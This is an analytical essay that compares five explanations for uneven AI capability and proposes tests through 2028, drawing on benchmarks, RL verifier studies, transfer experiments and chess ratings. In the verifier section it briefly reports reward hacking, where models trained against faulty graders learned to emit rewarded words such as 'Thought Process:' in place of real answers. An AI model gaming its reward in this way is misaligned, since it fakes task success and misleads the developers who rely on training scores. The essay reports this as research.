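# What rival explanations of uneven AI capability predict, and how results through 2028 could tell them apart

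## Uneven AI capability and five explanations for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are far better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder. A model that can solve an open problem in mathematics may miscount the mugs in a photograph. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" and disagree about its cause. The disagreement matters for forecasting because each proposed cause implies a different order in which AI will master the tasks it still fails at.

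In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks, but scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games in which the player receives no rules and no stated goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the way the test ran the model. The score tripled once OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condensed the record when it grew long. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this newer model scored 62.7% in September. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, though only with a special set-up, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. A gap of this kind can therefore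 close within months, and some of it may be due to the measurement.

Weaknesses in vision have lasted longer. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a library shelf with gaps between the volumes and asks whether two more books would fit. GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no on all three attempts. Over the whole test, people passed 93.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, passed 53.6%. Models are also worse than people at reading analogue clocks. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model now reads 66.7% of the clock faces in one test correctly, up from 13.3% a year earlier, while people read 89.1% correctly.

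### What "jagged" means

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some of 758 management consultants access to GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and gave others no AI. On tasks the model could do well, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business case designed to be too hard for it, they were 19 percentage points less likely than those without AI to get the right answer. The "frontier" is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do, and it is jagged because tasks that people find similarly difficult fall on both sides of it.

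The observation is older than the word. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for basic perception. What counts as jagged also depends on the comparison. People are uneven too, and nobody is equally good at everything, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure a model against a human population. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

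z = (x − μ) / σ

They cap extreme z-scores so that one superhuman score cannot outweigh the rest. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across tasks. The index is zero for a model that either beats people by the same margin on every task or trails them by the same margin on every task.

Their worked example uses two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and the index fell to 0.91. The newer model did better on both tasks, and its profile was smoother. With only two tasks, the example illustrates the method but provides little evidence about the models in general. The result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, since a different pair could have shown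 the profile growing rougher.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the kinds that people did better on. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest areas. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the test cannot show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

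### How a current model learns

Most of the explanations refer to some part of how developers train models. Training usually has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and a good deal of reasoning by imitating what people have written.

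Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows on a small scale how imitation can produce an uneven profile. He trained a tiny language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards. But it failed on a board one move from the solution and on one already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. The training examples explain these failures. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. A commercial model learns from a far wider range of material, and this experiment cannot show how much of its unevenness has the same origin.

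The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy likens this to practice. Because the model learns from scores and doesn't need human solutions to copy, it can come to surpass the people whose text it learned from. Developers have used RL to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which helps more on some tasks than on others. When Kelly and colleagues switched Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its reliability fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions and by 3 points on questions about images.

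The verifier is the program, person or other model that does the scoring. It may be a set of automatic tests for a piece of software, or an answer key for a contest problem. For the many tasks with no single right answer, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or model uses to grade the work. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* uses rubrics for its free-form answers. Rubrics let developers train models on more tasks, but the training is only as good as the criteria and the grader.

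A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an agreed scoring method, that researchers use to compare models. It resembles a verifier, but researchers use a benchmark to measure a model and a verifier in RL to improve one. The scoring rule can change how capable a model looks. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and required four correct attempts at each variant, its score fell to 63.0%. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell only from 97.8% to 92.4%. Much of what looks like a missing ability is an ability the model has but uses inconsistently.

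### The five explanations

Unevenness is "easy to observe and hard to explain" (*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, 2026), because researchers rarely know what a large model computes to reach an answer. Each of the current explanations therefore ties progress to something outside the model, either a property of tasks or a property of the people who build AI.

The verifiability explanation holds that AI advances fastest where a person or program can check a proposed answer quickly, cheaply and objectively, because RL then has a reliable score to work with. AI should therefore find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons before it can work out whether a novel diet benefits the general population, because a program can measure any candidate packing immediately, while each proposed diet would take years to test. Both examples come from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and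 verifier’s law*.

According to the data-abundance explanation, AI advances fastest at work with many recorded examples to learn from. It predicts that AI will learn to draw a watch showing 10:10, the time on almost every watch in an advertisement, before it learns to draw one showing 6:50. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested image generators on nearly the same task, using pictures with three clocks. When he named no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. When he asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 current models got all three right in only 34% of pictures.

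According to the tacit-knowledge explanation, AI lags where skill rests on know-how that practitioners have not written down, however often they use it. This predicts that AI will be able to answer questions from a standard chemistry textbook early and get a home-built laboratory instrument to work late. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes the instrument work as building a part, finding that it does not quite fit the purpose, and building another. She finds the same obstacle in office work, where a colleague who manages research grants has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to call about an exception.

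According to the task-horizon explanation, AI success depends mainly on how long a task takes a skilled person, whatever its subject, and the length AI can manage grows steadily. Researchers express that length as a time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that a model is predicted to complete at a stated rate, usually 50%. AI should therefore be able to correct a small error in a program well before it can run a software project for several months. One possible reason is that mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 100 independent steps without error only 37% of the time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) likewise models reliability as falling exponentially with the length of the task. Length may matter less in ordinary work, however. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' ratings of AI output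 on text-based job tasks, found that success did not fall steeply as tasks got longer.

Finally, on the commercial-effort explanation, uneven capability depends more on developers' choices than on the tasks themselves. AI advances fastest where developers choose to spend money, staff and training. Models should therefore become good at writing business software before they become good at an obscure board game, even though a program can easily check who won the game. The blogger kruer (2026) argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that the leading laboratories can teach a model almost any specific task that has clear levels of performance, but that specifying a task rigorously takes the time of costly experts. If he is right, what models can do will depend a good deal on which experts the laboratories decide to pay.

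More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the properties they rely on can affect one another. For example, a developer with enough money can buy recorded examples, commission rubrics or interview practitioners about what they know. The useful question is which property best predicts the next advance when their predictions differ.

### Why code and contest mathematics settle nothing

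The most famous successes of AI are in programming and mathematics, and all five explanations fit them. Automatic tests can check a program in seconds. The internet has a vast amount of code, often with discussion of its faults. Programmers can give a model most of the information it needs because, as Toner points out, a code base is text that they can paste in. Many programming jobs take minutes or hours, and larger ones divide into functions and files that a model can handle one at a time. Companies also pay well for the result.

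Contest mathematics has much the same combination. Each problem has an answer key, decades of past papers and worked solutions have been published, and contestants finish a paper within hours. Few customers want contest problems solved, but AI companies treat medals as proof that their models can reason and compete to win them.

A forecaster who held any of these explanations would therefore have expected progress in these two fields. Suppose one forecaster attributes uneven capability to verifiability and another to data abundance, and both had given a 95% chance that AI would win a gold medal at a mathematics contest. The medal would then give no reason to favour either explanation. If the first had said 80% and the second 20%, the medal would have been four times as probable under the first forecaster's view, and a neutral observer would have had reason to shift towards it.

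Tasks that could divide forecasters in this way are common in ordinary jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates 17,893 tasks from a United States database of occupations by how feasible it would be to train AI on them with RL. About 44% are ruled out because they require physical work. The other 10,045 average only 5.2 out of ten for ease of checking, one of the two lowest averages among the properties rated. Yet many of these tasks leave long written records or matter a great deal to employers. Legal argument has centuries of published judgments behind it and clients who pay by the hour, but no program can reliably tell a good brief from a bad one. In contrast, anyone can check a drawing of a clock at 6:50 at a glance, but photographers have rarely had a reason to photograph a clock at that time.

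## The verifiability explanation

The verifiability explanation rests on how RL trains a model, by repeatedly scoring its attempts and adjusting it. Because this takes many attempts, the cost and accuracy of each score matter a great deal. Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if people do the scoring, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders to score, whereas if a program does it, the main limit is computing power.

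### What a cheap and accurate score is worth

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics in 200 steps. In each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, so the run needed about 1.6 million scores. A program can compare an answer with an answer key almost instantly. If an expert had to read each attempt for ten minutes, scoring the same run would take about 273,000 hours, or 137 people working full time for a year.

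Errors in the scores add to the cost. Suppose 4 of a model's 16 attempts are correct. A perfect verifier rewards those four and no others. An erratic judge who accepts 60% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones will reward, on average, 2.4 correct attempts and 6 wrong ones. This still pushes the model in the right direction, because a correct attempt is slightly more likely to earn the reward, but the push is weak. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier's accuracy in one number:

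J = share of correct attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

J is 1 for the perfect verifier and 0.1 for the erratic judge. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the average push is proportional to J, so the model would need about ten times as many attempts to learn the same amount from the judge, and the 137 years of expert reading would become nearly 1,400. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues found this boundary in practice when they added artificial errors to the scores of a model learning to program. A model also learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because there is no success to reinforce.

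RL tolerates random verifier errors fairly well. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learning to program reached a best score of 0.892 when the verifier misjudged 5% of correct and 5% of wrong attempts, and 0.869 when it misjudged 30% of each. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more harmful, so a low error rate is not enough to make a task safe to train on. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one, the verifier wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound verifier. In another, an AI judge tended to approve responses that opened like a piece of reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

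### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this reasoning into a general claim, which he called verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** a verifier can check many solutions at once.
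- **Low noise:** the score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** the verifier can rank many solutions to the same problem, and does not just pass or fail them.

As evidence, Wei notes that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones.

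Wei forecast that any solvable problem with all five properties would be solved "in the next few years". The forecast is broad but hard to refute, because a defender can say that an unsolved problem was never solvable or that a few years have not yet passed. A forecaster could make the claim easier to test by naming problems that are known to have a solution and setting a deadline, such as the end of 2028.

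The fifth property excludes some problems that are easy to check. Keles, a blogger who writes about the limits of language models, gives the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors, but a wrong answer gives no hint of how to improve it. Wei observes that most benchmarks also mark each answer right or wrong, and that a developer can get a graded score by averaging over many questions. Averaging helps when the model already solves some of the questions, but not when the task is a single hard problem that no attempt has solved.

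Karpathy says that a task a model can practice must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. The last two conditions overlap with Wei's list, but resetting is separate. For example, a negotiator may know exactly how much a deal was worth but be unable to hold the same meeting again. When a task doesn't meet these conditions, Karpathy expects AI to progress more slowly and to depend on imitating people or on skills carried over from other tasks.

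### Three meanings of "verifiable"

A task can count as verifiable because someone can check a solution to the specific problem being solved. For example, a program can measure a proposed packing of hexagons without knowing the best possible packing. AI can then search for an answer to that one problem. Google's AlphaEvolve does this by generating candidates, scoring them and building on the best.

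Contest mathematics is different, as Kim explains in *Rethinking Verifiability*. Without the answer key, checking an answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. But developers have keys for thousands of similar problems, so they can train a model on those and hope that the skill carries over to new ones. They can train a model to forecast in the same way, using past events whose outcomes are known, although nobody can yet check a forecast about next year.

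An essay or a legal argument may have neither a direct check nor an answer key, so the developer needs a reliable judge of quality, either a person or a model. Judges can score almost anything, but they make more mistakes than direct checks or answer keys do. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a simple program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

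Whether an answer is easy to check is different from whether the question has a definite answer. Toner points out that a proposed chemical reaction either works or does not, but finding out takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that must meet a set of formal constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is easy.

### Making a task checkable

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Once someone has written thorough tests for a programming problem, a computer can check any number of solutions. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) applies the idea to open-ended requests by recasting them as multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. On average across seven open-ended benchmarks, two models trained this way scored 2.6 and 3.29 points higher than the same models given the usual training on human preferences.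 Rubrics are another form of preparation. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that AI itself keeps expanding the range of work that people can measure.

A task can also become checkable because models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* had 12 models, released over several years, try to reproduce a published AI experiment, and marked each attempt against 14 requirements. The earliest attempts were so poor that a verifier could hardly have told them apart. With later models, the same requirements distinguished better attempts from worse ones. The task would have looked unsuitable for RL in 2023, but this was because the attempts were too poor.

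This makes the explanation hard to refute after the fact. If AI becomes good at drafting contracts, a supporter can say that rubrics made contracts checkable. If it doesn't, the supporter can say that the rubrics were too noisy. Either account may be true, but both are given after the result is known. For a fair test, someone must rate each task's verifiability before the results arrive and state which kinds of preparation the rating assumes. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, which scores tasks from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, shows that such ratings are practical.

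### Do the skills carry over?

The main objection is that a model may learn general skills from checkable tasks and use them elsewhere, which researchers call transfer. Toner's examples of such skills are noticing a mistake and going back, and breaking a problem into smaller pieces. If transfer were complete, AI would improve at essays as fast as at equations, and verifiability would not predict where AI improves fastest.

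Transfer between checkable tasks can be large. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues further trained a model on logic puzzles alone, first by imitation and then by RL. Its ceiling on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 16% to 36%. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics also raised puzzle scores, from about 9% to between 21% and 24%, but it made the model worse at programming.

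Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked further afield. They tested more than 20 models that other developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, by RL on mathematics alone and measured transfer with an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks ÷ average relative gain in mathematics)

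The index was 79.6 for other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and planning, and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Both figures overstate the improvement, because each depends heavily on one test where a low starting score made the relative gain very large. On one planning test, the model rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the published scores give an index of about 15 for other reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 54.3% on that test, so the low starting score may have come from the way Huan and colleagues ran it. The 29.3 falls to about 5 without one test of conversational question answering.

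The direction of transfer also varies. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on identical mathematics problems, Qwen's planning score rose from 54.3% to 66.1%, while Gemma's fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a test of software tool use, Qwen got worse and Gemma improved. Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL mostly changes which problem-solving strategies a model prefers. A different task would then benefit only if it needs the strategies that the mathematics training rewarded.

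The most informative experiment is in *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026). They trained copies of the same model either on mathematics with an answer key or on ordinary chat requests with a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. They then measured how often an AI judge preferred each copy's replies to those of a reference model on two sets of open-ended requests. The last column below gives the gain from mathematics as a share of the gain from chat training.

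| Model and test | Before RL | After mathematics | After chat | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 14.2% | 35.6% | 63.6% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 45.6% | 69.0% | 85.1% | 59% |

Training on mathematics thus improved conversation roughly half to two-thirds as much as direct training did. A second AI judge gave lower scores but ranked the copies in the same order. The true share could be higher, since a reward model and an AI judge may favor similar responses, which would inflate the chat-trained copy's score.

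The results in the other direction are harder for the verifiability explanation to account for. The smaller model scored 71.6% on a standard mathematics test before RL, 79.8% after training on mathematics, and 79.2% after training on chat without an answer key. The verifier made a clearer difference only on harder contest problems, where scores rose from 7.7% to 14.3% after mathematics training and to 11.7% after chat training. These are small models after short training runs, and the advantage of an exact verifier may grow as the problems get harder.

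Creative writing shows less transfer. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared models trained for mathematics with similar models trained on varied requests using a reward model. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across chat and creative writing, though their training differed in other ways too. *R2-Write* (2026) finds that long reasoning before answering improves writing much less than it improves mathematics.

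The share in the table above is one way to judge whether transfer counts against the explanation. If training on checkable tasks alone gave the largest models 90% or more of the gain from direct training across most hard-to-check work, a task's own verifiability would be a poor guide to when AI masters it. A share below about a third would support the explanation. The results for conversation fall between these two thresholds.

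Another measure of transfer is how much extra training it requires. The discussion *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks* asks whether matching direct training would take at least ten times as many examples from checkable tasks. One participant guesses three to ten times for closely related tasks. If developers tripled training on checkable tasks every year, a threefold barrier would delay progress on hard-to-check tasks by one year and a tenfold barrier by about two. Much of the gap could then close by the end of 2028. But more checkable training may not be enough. Yin and colleagues also tested a model that another team had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions. It scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as their own mathematics-trained copy. If larger models level off in the same way, the gap will remain until developers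 find a reliable way to score open-ended work itself.

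## The commercial-effort explanation, and checkable tasks that developers neglect

The commercial-effort explanation attributes uneven AI capability to developers' choices about which data to put into pretraining, which tasks the model will practise in RL, and which benchmark scores to chase. A model gets no practice at a task until a developer decides to provide some, however easy the task is to check. These choices take money and staff, so developers can make them for only a fraction of the work that people do. If the explanation is right, forecasters could predict the next model's strengths better from a developer's purchase orders than from how easy each task is to check.

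For much of this practice, developers need RL environments, which consist of the software and files a model works with and the actions it may take. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, which traders use to look up financial data. The model might have to find the five-year growth rates of several companies, and a grader would compare its figures with the correct ones.

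Training a model on work without an answer key takes more preparation. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, who runs the data supplier Mercor, says that an expert writing a rubric for a slide deck has to foresee the different good decks a model could produce and the dozens of mistakes it could make. The model can't write the rubric reliably itself. It might get half the criteria wrong, which is too noisy for training. Progress on such work therefore depends on how much expert time a developer buys.

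### Karpathy's four factors

Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, adds developers' choices to his earlier account of verifiability:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

An AI model drafted this formula in a summary of a talk by Karpathy, who read the summary and published it. In the talk itself, he spoke more loosely of "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" The difference matters because if the factors multiply, performance on a checkable task that developers ignore should hardly improve, whereas if they add, it should still improve somewhat.

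Karpathy gives no scale for any factor, and the factors overlap, because developers focus on tasks that are worth money and then buy data for them. But the factors can also differ for the same task. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 have almost no direct commercial value, yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 99.9% score on them among the model's headline results, well above the 62.7% that ARC Prize measured. The formula wrongly predicts a low score here if economic value means revenue, and if economic value includes publicity, it is hard to distinguish from attention. A test of the explanation should therefore measure what developers do rather than what a task is worth.

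### What developers spend

Reported figures for spending on RL environments differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three to five times into 2026. Even if "tens of millions" meant $90 million, fivefold growth would bring it to less than half of $1 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the $1 billion was a plan and Wing VC's figure covers only suppliers that focus on coding and computer use.

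Mercor's accounts give a firmer figure for 2026. 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts, who worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, according to Foody. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) puts the total for the six largest at about $500 million a year, although this includes ordinary data labelling.

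Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, and Foody gives a wider range of $50 to $10,000. He also says some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, a price he mentions for legal tasks, that many would cost $100 million, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026. So probably either most tasks in such large orders cost much less than $2,000, or the orders are recent.

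Figures by profession are scarcer. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the rate recruiters advertise for attorneys, while Foody uses $150 an hour to illustrate the cost of an expert's time. Hourly rates don't show how much expert time developers buy.

These purchases are also only part of the effort. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL. For a task that costs $2,000 to buy, computing would be more than half the total expense. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 is about $19 billion, far more than any reported budget for environments.

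### Chess

Chess is a good case for telling the explanations apart. The rules determine who has won, an engine can score a position in a fraction of a second, and players have published millions of games. But few customers would pay a language model to play, because free engines already beat every human. The verifiability and data-abundance explanations both predict strong play. The commercial-effort explanation predicts that a model's strength will depend on whether its developer happened to take an interest in chess.

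*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* uses games to estimate ratings on the scale of the chess site Lichess. It gives a program that moves at random a rating of 400.

| Model and reasoning effort | Released | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 345 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | November 2025 | 1963 | 51 |
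| GPT-5.4, high | March 2026 | 1148 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5, high | April 2026 | 378 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | July 2026 | 1587 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1867 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 |

The best of these, Gemini 4 Carbon, would rate about 2132 on the scale that the International Chess Federation uses for tournament players. That is the level of a strong club player. A grandmaster needs 2500. The standard formula for the expected score of a player rated d points below an opponent is:

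expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 11 points in 100 games against a player rated 2500 (d = 368), and about 2 against one rated 2800, the level of the world's best players. Its rating is uncertain because it rests on only 13 games.

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but its chess rating would be only about 1763 among tournament players. Chess is at least as easy to check as mathematics, so ease of checking alone does not explain the difference.

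Changes over time are even harder to explain by verifiability. At its best reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rated 523, not far above the random program's 400, a month after GPT-5.4 had reached 1148. Yet that April, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.5 as the new leader on a score called Natural Intelligence, so it was not a weak model in general. Chess had not become harder to check. A change in training priorities could account for the fall, but so could a fault in how the test ran GPT-5.5.

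Karpathy's own example is the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data to the pretraining. GPT-4 did rate higher than the June 2023 chat version of GPT-3.5, which rates −250, but it rated far lower than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text rather than holding a conversation. The GPT-3.5 generation had apparently already learned a good deal of chess that its chat versions could not use. Data may be necessary for such a skill, but how the developer trains the model afterwards also matters.

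Chess ratings are safest to compare within a single test, because the same model can get very different ratings on different tests. OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1334 in the Lichess ranking. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave it 758 at low reasoning effort, while Chessdom reports an estimated human rating of 1686 from a contest on Google's Kaggle platform.

Models improve at chess when someone trains them for it. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues tested 13 language models in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. A small model that the researchers trained on chess improved a great deal.

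A team at Princeton went much further by building part of a chess engine into a language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that this model, Queen, rates 2697, above the grandmaster threshold. Without the engine's network, it rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen shows that a developer who cared about chess could have a grandmaster-level model today, but not that ordinary training on games would be enough.

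### Banking and consulting

Financial analysis and consulting are the opposite of chess. No program can reliably grade a pitch to investors, but customers pay a great deal for one, and developers have bought large amounts of training for this kind of work. According to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, Mercor's benchmark for it has 480 tasks, 160 each from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The model has to find what it needs in a simulated office with more than 160 files on average.

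BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace* reports that the best models got about a quarter of the tasks right in January 2026. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.7% in investment banking, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the January figure covers all three professions and because in September Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, revised the tasks and stopped rewarding noncommittal answers. Models also improved at many other things over those months, so the rise does not show how much the targeted training contributed.

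An experiment that Mercor (2026) published in September isolates that contribution. Mercor used RL to train an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 1,928 expert-written tasks. The model's first-attempt success rate on separate test tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, with the largest gain in consulting. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Some leading developers may buy 26 times as many tasks in a month.

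The gain is good evidence that effort can improve hard-to-check work, since the model was otherwise the same. But the gain may overstate the benefit to a real bank, because Mercor made both the training tasks and the test, and sells such tasks.

The best models still score low on the same kind of work when the test is harder. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 domains, including finance and quantitative trading, chosen for their value to users of frontier models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% overall, and Kan and colleagues describe the finance and legal tasks as extremely difficult. Part of the difficulty comes from the scoring, since by default a partly correct answer to these tasks earns no credit.

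Supporters of the verifiability explanation can accept all these results, since the money paid for rubrics that made the work easier to check. The real disagreement is about how much improvement a given sum buys. If verifiability matters most, a million dollars should buy far more progress in chess than in banking. If effort matters most, the two amounts should be similar. To compare them, a researcher could calculate how much of the distance to an expert's score the training covers:

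share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (expert's score − score before)

If an expert would score 100% on Mercor's test, the training closed about 13% of the model's gap to the expert. A chess experiment with the same model and budget would complete the comparison.

### Does spending follow progress?

A correlation between spending and capability would not show which explanation is right, because developers may spend where they expect quick progress. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers look for work that is both valuable and "quantifiable". If so, verifiability would both attract spending and make training succeed, and the effect of spending would look larger than it is. Success also brings in customers, whose payments fund more training in the same field.

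Like the verifiability explanation, the commercial-effort explanation is easy to defend after the fact, because a supporter can infer developers' effort from the results. A forecaster therefore has to record that effort before any gain appears, and compare tasks that were about equally easy to train on.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* rates jobs on RL feasibility, without considering what developers spend. Office and administrative jobs average 53.2 out of 100, and business and financial jobs average 50.4. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* provides one measure of developers' attention by counting the occupations that public AI benchmarks cover. They cover 21 of 51 occupations in office and administrative work (41%) and 33 of 48 in business and finance (69%). If attention drives progress, AI should improve faster at business and financial work between now and 2028, even though office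 work is slightly easier to train on. Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of attention because developers keep many of their training priorities secret.

A sudden change of priorities provides better evidence, especially if its cause has nothing to do with how easy the task is. Google's chess contest may be such a case. In August 2025, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced public matches between leading models. Google's rating in the Lichess ranking rose by 1,618 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro in June and Gemini 3 Pro in November. OpenAI's rose by 345 points between GPT-5 at medium effort in August and GPT-5.1 at high effort in November. Google's extra gain of nearly 1,300 points is what we would expect if it had begun to train for chess.

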